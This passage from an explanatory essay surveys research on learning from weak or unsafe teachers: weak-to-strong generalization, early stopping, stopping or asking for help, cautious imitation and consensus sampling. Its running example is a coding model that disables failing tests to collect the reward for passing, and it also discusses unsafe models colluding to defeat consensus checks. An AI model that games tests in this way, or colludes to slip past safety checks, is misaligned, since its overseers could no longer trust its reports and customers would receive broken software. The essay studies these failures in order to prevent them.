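The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 15 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, so PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

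GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. Students trained as reward models usually recovered only about 10%, which is discouraging for safety. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing.

Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term helped less, or lowered performance, when the student was only slightly stronger than the teacher.

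### Stopping before the student copies the mistakes

With unlimited data and training, a student should become a perfect copy of its weak teacher, with a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much stronger than the teacher. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data.

Stopping at the best moment raised PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But the team could find that moment only by checking the student against correct answers. When they instead stopped when the student agreed most with the teacher's labels, PGR was about 10 points lower than at the best moment. The coding company might do better if programmers carefully checked a few hundred tasks with failed tests, because it could then stop training when the new model did best on those.

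Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, explain why a best moment exists in a simple kind of neural network. The teacher is a small network that learned from correct answers, so its only mistakes come from its size. The student is infinitely large and learns from the teacher's answers. These answers are a sum of patterns, some of which the student learns faster than others. After training for a time t, it has learned a share

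1 − e^(−ψt)

of a pattern, where ψ is the speed at which it learns that pattern. Suppose ψ is 1 for the correct pattern and 0.01 for the teacher's mistakes.

| Training time | Share of the correct pattern learned | Share of the mistakes learned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 5% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% |
| 500 | 100% | 99% |

In Oliveira and Paquette's formulas, the student's error is never smaller than the square of the teacher's, when both are measured as a share of the whole target. If the teacher's error is 10%, the student's is at least 1%. For a target made of a single pattern, stopping at the best time brings the student's error within a constant factor of this limit, provided the teacher is large enough to learn the pattern. A student that trains forever ends with the teacher's error. Oliveira and Paquette have not proved that these approximate formulas are exact for these networks, but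 the formulas closely match simulations.

Early stopping fails in two cases. If the teacher is too small to represent part of the target, that part is missing from its labels, and no stopping time gives the student more than a modest improvement. If the target has several patterns, one stopping time may not be best for all of them. By the time the student has learned a slow but useful pattern, it may have begun to copy the teacher's mistakes about a faster one. In one such example, the student's smallest error is proportional to the teacher's error to the power 5/3, instead of the best possible power of 2. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.001 would lead to a student error of 0.00001, ten times the best possible value.

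Other theoretical work supports stopping early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with plenty of data, a strong student can reach a point where it gives the right answer for every training example, including those the teacher labelled wrongly. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that too much training on a teacher's data can make a student forget skills the teacher lacked. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training, and finds that the quality of the weak teacher limits how good the student can become.

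However, early stopping protects the student only from mistakes that are harder to learn than the task. The older coding model's fault is a simple, regular habit, so a student might learn it as quickly as anything else. The mistakes would then also have a ψ of 1 in the table, and no stopping time would separate them from the correct pattern. Burns and colleagues raise a similar concern about systematic errors that are easy to learn. A student that seems to have escaped the habit can also develop it later, as most of Khalifa and colleagues' models did when they practised for reward.

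### Harms that appear too late

Learning from results makes a student safer only if the harm shows up in the results. Suppose the new coding model disables tests, and the company traces a customer's problem back to a disabled test in one case out of 20. The model would disable 20 tests, on average, before the first bad result, and the chance that the first 20 would bring no bad result is 36%. Meanwhile, each disabled test would earn the reward for passing.

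Some harms also appear only after somebody has caused them, which may be too late to learn. Arbon and colleagues describe northern quolls, small Australian predators that often die from eating poisonous cane toads, and a quoll killed by its first toad has no chance to learn to avoid them.

One answer is to let the learner experience a weaker version of the harm. Researchers made quolls less likely to attack toads by giving them toad-flavoured baits that were unpleasant but not lethal. Some quolls given this kind of training survived after release and appeared to pass their aversion on to their young. The coding company could similarly let the new model practise on copies of its software that no customer uses, and use hidden tests to lower the reward whenever the model disables a visible test.

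The company would have to know about the harm before it could build such an exercise, and the agent might not learn the lesson. Quolls that conservationists had moved to an island without predators lost their wariness of dingoes within 13 generations. Researchers tried and failed to restore it by giving quolls electric shocks in the presence of a live dingo. Arbon and colleagues think that experienced adults may need to take part in such training. If they are right, removing the teacher too early could leave the agent unable to learn some lessons from results alone.

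A learner can also benefit from what others have found out. Torresian crows have learned to eat only the tongues of cane toads, which are less poisonous than the rest of the toad, and some evidence suggests they learn this from one another. Reports of past software failures could similarly help a coding model. But a report exists only if somebody noticed the failure and found its cause, so they will leave out the harms that are hardest to detect.

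The company could also make the switch one kind of task at a time. The new model would learn from results on tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and keep learning from a teacher on the rest. The older model would be a poor teacher for tasks with failed tests, so the company would need programmers or a safer model to demonstrate those. This works only for dangers the company can recognise in advance, and some tasks may have neither a safe teacher nor a safe way to practise.

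## When to stop acting or ask for help

When a task has no safe teacher and no safe way to practise, the learner can still stop or ask for help. To do this, it has to recognise when it doesn't know enough to act. The infants on slopes did so when they took their mothers' advice only near the limit of their own ability. In several methods for AI systems, the learner judges this by comparing several teachers, or different explanations of its teacher's behaviour, and acts only where they agree.

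### Stopping at the first disagreement

Many policies can fit the same demonstrations and still differ in situations that the demonstrations do not cover. Goel and colleagues use these differences to decide when a learner should stop. Their method, SeqRejectron, needs full demonstrations from the training conditions, and records from the new conditions that show which situations the teacher passed through but not what it did. For a self-driving car, those records could be dashcam footage from another city. The method then has four steps:

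1. Keep every policy that matches all the demonstrated actions.
2. Choose one of them, the base policy, to act.
3. Use the records from the new conditions to choose a few of the others as validators.
4. Follow the base policy until a validator would act differently, and stop before taking that action.

Goel and colleagues require *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means the learner stops in at most a small share ε of runs in the training conditions. Soundness means that, in the new conditions, the learner performs at most ε worse on average before it stops than the teacher would under the same stopping rule.

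Suppose the older coding model always disables a test that has failed three times. The base policy, A, and the validators, B and C, all fit its records.

| Situation | A | B | C | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new task arrives | Read the code | Read the code | Read the code | Reads the code |
| The program is ready | Run the tests | Run the tests | Run the tests | Runs the tests |
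| A test fails for the third time | Disable it | Disable it | Disable it | Disables it |
| The task requires a change to a customer's database | Change it | Copy it first | Change it | Stops |

The learner stops before it touches the database, because the records don't show whether to make a copy first. But it disables the test, because all three policies do. This still satisfies soundness, since the teacher would have done the same. More validators would not help, because every policy that fits the records disables the test. Extra demonstrations can make the learner less safe. If no test in the records had failed three times, one of the validators might have reported the failure, and the learner would have stopped.

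### Why a few validators are enough

Goel and colleagues prove that a small set of validators is enough. Using every policy that fits as a validator would be the most cautious choice, but in a large collection almost any action would be rejected by at least one policy, so the learner would hardly ever act.

The danger is that the base policy departs from the teacher's policy before any validator objects. Nobody knows which of the remaining policies is the teacher's, so the validators have to work against all of them. Imagine an opponent who picks one policy, the challenger, at random from some distribution. We draw K validators from the same distribution and note when each of the K + 1 policies first disagrees with the base policy on a recorded run. The draws are interchangeable, so each has the same chance of being first. The chance that the challenger disagrees strictly before all the validators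 is therefore at most

1/(K + 1).

With 19 validators, that is 5%.

So far we have assumed that we know the opponent's distribution, but the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, removes this assumption. Because there is a good reply to every distribution the opponent might use, there is also a single random way of choosing validators that works just as well against every challenger, including the teacher's own policy. The number of validators depends only on the risk we accept, not on the length of the task or the number of policies.

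The amount of data does depend on the number of policies, N. With n demonstrations and n records from the new conditions, the stopping rate and the extra cost both shrink roughly in proportion to

√(ln N / n).

Halving them takes about four times as much data, while squaring the number of policies only doubles the amount needed. A simpler method that judges each step separately would need about H² times as much data for a task with H steps, or 10,000 times as much for 100 steps.

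These bounds are for policies that always act the same way in the same situation. Language models usually choose at random, so two policies can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. For such policies, the learner adds up the squared Hellinger distance,

1 − Σ √[P(x) Q(x)],

and stops when the total passes a limit. If the base policy disables 10% of failed tests and a validator disables 1%, each failed test adds about 0.024. With a limit of 0.1, the learner stops at the fifth failed test. This version needs far more demonstrations. The proven requirement grows as 1/ε⁵, and Goel and colleagues show that it cannot grow more slowly than 1/ε³ for any learner that acts with one of the candidate policies.

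If none of the candidates matches the teacher exactly, the guarantee weakens. When the best candidate differs from the teacher in 1% of runs, the bound on both kinds of error is around 10%, ignoring constants.

The team also tried a simplified version on a simulated moon lander that had learned in still air. With 30 demonstrations, 30 records from windy conditions and three validators, the lander rarely handed over control in still air but reliably did so in wind. The windy records matter because the method gives no guarantee for conditions that nobody has recorded.

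### Asking the teacher

A learner that can still reach its teacher can ask for help instead of stopping. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that, when uncertain, asks its teacher to choose the action. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the teacher, gives each a weight, and raises the weights of those that predict the teacher's choices well.

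At each step, the imitator considers only the leading models. A model is leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that model and all models ranked above it. For example, if the weights are 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04 and α is 0.1, only the first two models are leading, because 0.06 is less than a tenth of 0.96. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. When the leading models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the teacher for help.

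| After a failed test | First model | Second model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Disable the test | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Report the failure | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Ask the teacher | – | – | 0.30 |

If even one leading model gives disabling the test zero probability, the imitator won't disable it on its own. So as long as the true model of the teacher is among the leading models, the imitator never does anything on its own that the teacher would never do. The true model stays among them throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes this probability at least 99%.

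A smaller α makes the imitator safer but also makes it ask for help more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking still falls towards zero, because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. They also tested the method on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. It asked the agent for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

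The proven limit on the sum of cubes is much looser than this result. It is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight, whereas the actual sum cannot have been much above 487.

Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the learner could start again after a mistake. This imitator gets only one attempt, which is closer to how a company deals with a real customer. But it would still learn a partly unsafe teacher's habits. If the teacher is an older coding model that disables 10% of failed tests, the imitator's leading models of it will converge on that rate, and the imitator will disable tests just as often without asking for help.

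### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

A KL penalty for departing from an ordinary imitator can fail because the imitator leaves some probability on simple acts that its teacher would never perform. Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator as the reference model instead. Let T be the teacher's policy, C the cautious imitator and S the policy in training. If the true model is among the leading ones, C never gives an action a higher probability than T does, so

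KL(S‖C) ≥ KL(S‖T).

Any policy within a KL limit of this imitator is also within the same limit of the teacher. If the teachers are programmers who never disable a test, the imitator gives zero probability to disabling a test, so any policy that might disable one has an infinite penalty.

Cohen and colleagues call this principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The cautious imitator rules out any action that, as far as it can tell, the teacher might never take, while an ordinary imitator rules out only actions it knows the teacher would never take. The teacher has to be trustworthy only about the harm in question, so programmers who write mediocre code could be suitable teachers if they never disable tests.

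The imitator may sometimes give almost no probability to any action. The agent must then be free not to act, and ideally it would ask a person. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving unfinished runs no reward, so that the agent acts whenever the limit allows. They also accept that the limit could keep a very capable agent from using good strategies that no human would think of.

Nobody can yet run this method on a large language model. The guarantee holds only if the imitator's list includes the true model of the teacher, and a list long enough to include a model of a human programmer makes the calculation intractable. The developer also has to set α well below the true model's starting weight without knowing what that weight is.

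A group of separately trained networks could stand in for the leading models. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. Ten networks trained in the same way on the same data might all assign a 1% probability to disabling a test, so the lowest of the ten estimates would still be 1%.

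*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that pursues reward and hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes pursuing reward risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy will not cause any given simple event before a mentor has caused it. If a mentor disabled one test, the guarantee would therefore no longer cover that act. This method also has no computable version yet.

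### How often a learner has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how much help a learner needs when some mistakes are irreparable. It gives each action a probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiplies these probabilities over all rounds. A learner that is 99.9% safe in each round therefore has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds. The learner never sees these probabilities, so it can learn about danger only from a mentor who shows it what to do.

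Without further assumptions, a learner whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the learner learns nothing about one section by asking in another. With 10,000 sections and a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least nine out of ten sections. In the proof's construction, a wrong guess carries on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe, but the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is less than 1 in 70,000.

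The learner can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, and if an action that is right in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues combine two rules. The learner mostly follows policies that have matched the mentor's past answers, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks for help whenever its situation differs too much from every one in which the mentor has chosen the proposed action, which keeps each mistake small. Over a long enough period, the learner becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero.

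How long that takes depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. The number of questions grows with the number of rounds T roughly as

T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)).

If we ignore constants and slower-growing factors, a learner with one feature would ask for help about 100,000 times in a million rounds, and a learner with ten features would ask about 720,000 times. A coding task has far more than ten features, so this bound does not guarantee that a coding model would ask rarely enough to be practical.

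A learner must also get useful work done. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner that tries one to find out may be stuck with low reward, but a mentor can tell it which to choose. Under assumptions similar to those of the earlier work, they prove that a learner can come close to the mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often. They compare the learner with a mentor who starts from the same place, so a learner that causes a disaster isn't judged successful just because it copes well afterwards.

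All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe. The older coding model would be inexpensive to run and always available, but it would be a poor mentor after failed tests.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers a learner that has no mentor but can decline to act in unfamiliar situations. The learner can still learn, but only if some of the situations it meets are close to what it already knows, because otherwise it has no safe way to explore.

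### Several teachers, some of them unsafe

A company with several models to learn from may not know which of them are safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes giving a response only if enough of the models could plausibly have produced it. The method needs only the probability that each model assigns to the response, which is easy to calculate for a language model. It does not inspect the response for faults, which is an advantage because some faults, such as a carefully hidden security flaw in a program, can be impossible to find that way.

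Suppose there are k models and the developer assumes that at least s of them are safe:

1. Pick a model at random and draw a response y from it.
2. Accept y with probability (average of the s lowest probabilities for y) / (average of all k probabilities for y).
3. If the response fails this test, try again, up to R times in all.
4. If every attempt fails, abstain.

The chance of an unsafe response, or risk, is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In one attempt, the chance of drawing and accepting a response y equals the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to y. That average cannot exceed y's average probability under the s safest models, and R attempts multiply the chance by at most R. The developer does not have to know which models are safe or define what counts as unsafe.

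Suppose the company combines the older coding model with a second model and sets s to 1. Each response is a short description of what to do after a failed test.

| Response | Older model | Second model | Chance of acceptance | Result with R = 1 | Result with R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | 90% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 93.5% |
| Disable the test | 10% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.16% |
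| Report the failure | 0% | 39.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Abstain | – | – | – | 39.9% | 6.4% |

With three attempts, the sampler disables a test about once in 640 cases, which is within the limit of three times the second model's risk. It never reports the failure, because the older model never does. The sampler rules out any response that only one model would give, whether the response is honest or dishonest.

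If each attempt succeeds with probability Z, the probability that all R attempts fail and the sampler abstains is (1 − Z)^R. Here Z is 0.601, but in practice it could be tiny, since two safe models may write different but equally good programs. Kalai and colleagues note that the overlap between language models may shrink exponentially with response length.

To limit abstention as well as risk, the method needs most of its models to be safe and the safe models to overlap. With three models, two of them safe and with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9^R. Allowing 20 attempts lowers that limit to 12%, but it also raises the risk limit to 20 times the safe models' average risk. The risk limit applies to each prompt separately, so risk adds up over many prompts. In the example with R = 3, a company that handled 1,000 failed tests should expect one or two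 of them to be disabled.

### A repair that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often and is fragile when someone controls the unsafe models. Together, those models can give safe responses very low probabilities. This lowers the average that determines whether a response is accepted, so safe responses are rejected more often.

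Reliable consensus sampling, a proposed fix, stores the responses it has rejected. If all R attempts fail, it takes the few that came closest to acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the probabilities from the models that give it the highest probability, then returns the response with the largest total. Very low probabilities from manipulated models then have much less influence.

Cui and colleagues compared the methods using simulated unsafe models, which they made by altering the probabilities of safe ones. They reported how often the final response came from a safe model and how often the method abstained. Subtracting both rates from 100% gives the share of responses that came from an unsafe model.

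| Method and conditions | From a safe model | Abstained | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, unsafe minority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Repair, unsafe minority | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Consensus sampling, unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Repair, unsafe models collude | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The repair gives far more responses from safe models than consensus sampling does, but also about twice as many from unsafe ones. The headline comparison of 83% with 20% doesn't show this because it counts every abstention as a failure. We can instead count a good response as worth 1, an abstention as worth 0, and every response from an unsafe model as harmful. When a minority of models are unsafe, the repair is then better than consensus sampling only if the harm is less than about 6.7. If the harm were 20, the value used earlier for a disabled test, consensus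 sampling would be better than the repair, but abstaining every time would be better than either.

A more serious criticism is that, under collusion, more than nine in ten of the responses consensus sampling gave came from unsafe models. This does not contradict the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, because an unsafe model can write a safe response and their limit applies to the response itself, whichever model wrote it. The experiment did not measure whether the responses were harmful.

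Cui and colleagues also give a limit on the repair's risk, but it includes an extra term,

(1 − Z)^R × (chance that the fallback response is unsafe).

This term becomes negligible when R is large enough compared with 1/Z. But if Z is 0.01 and R is 9, the method falls back 91% of the time, and the limit barely constrains what it does then. The repair's safety is therefore least certain when the original would usually have abstained.

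### What stopping costs

A learner that asks too often uses up the time it was supposed to save. In the coding example, a repair is worth 1 and a disabled test −20, so replacing a disabled test with a repair gains 21. If asking a programmer always leads to a repair and the interruption is worth −0.5, the new model should ask whenever its chance of disabling the test is above 0.5/21, or about 2.4%. The methods based on disagreement don't use this calculation. They would stop even if the policies differed only on a variable name, so a developer would first need to group harmless alternatives together.

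Shared errors are harder to handle because they cause no disagreement. Suppose two models each disable 10% of failed tests. If they do so independently, both will disable the same test only 1% of the time, and comparing them will reveal most of the faults. If both do it on the hardest tasks, where neither can find a repair, they may agree nearly every time. Consensus sampling would then disable about 10% of failed tests. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a fault planted in one model than against prompts that can make many models misbehave. Using models from different developers may help, but not if all the developers rewarded clean test reports.

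The learner also needs a safe point at which to stop. A chatbot can give no answer, but a coding model that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable. Goel and colleagues' basic guarantee covers only what happens before the learner stops, so a learner driving a car could meet it by giving up control just before an unavoidable crash. They therefore also analyse a stronger version, which covers the whole task, including what happens after the teacher takes over. A learner that meets it can only rarely hand over a situation that the teacher cannot rescue.

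That version needs a teacher who is ready to take over and able to finish the task safely. For the coding company, that teacher would be a programmer on call rather than the older model. The company could also have the new model work on a copy of the software and make its changes live only after the last check, so that stopping before then leaves the customer's version unchanged.
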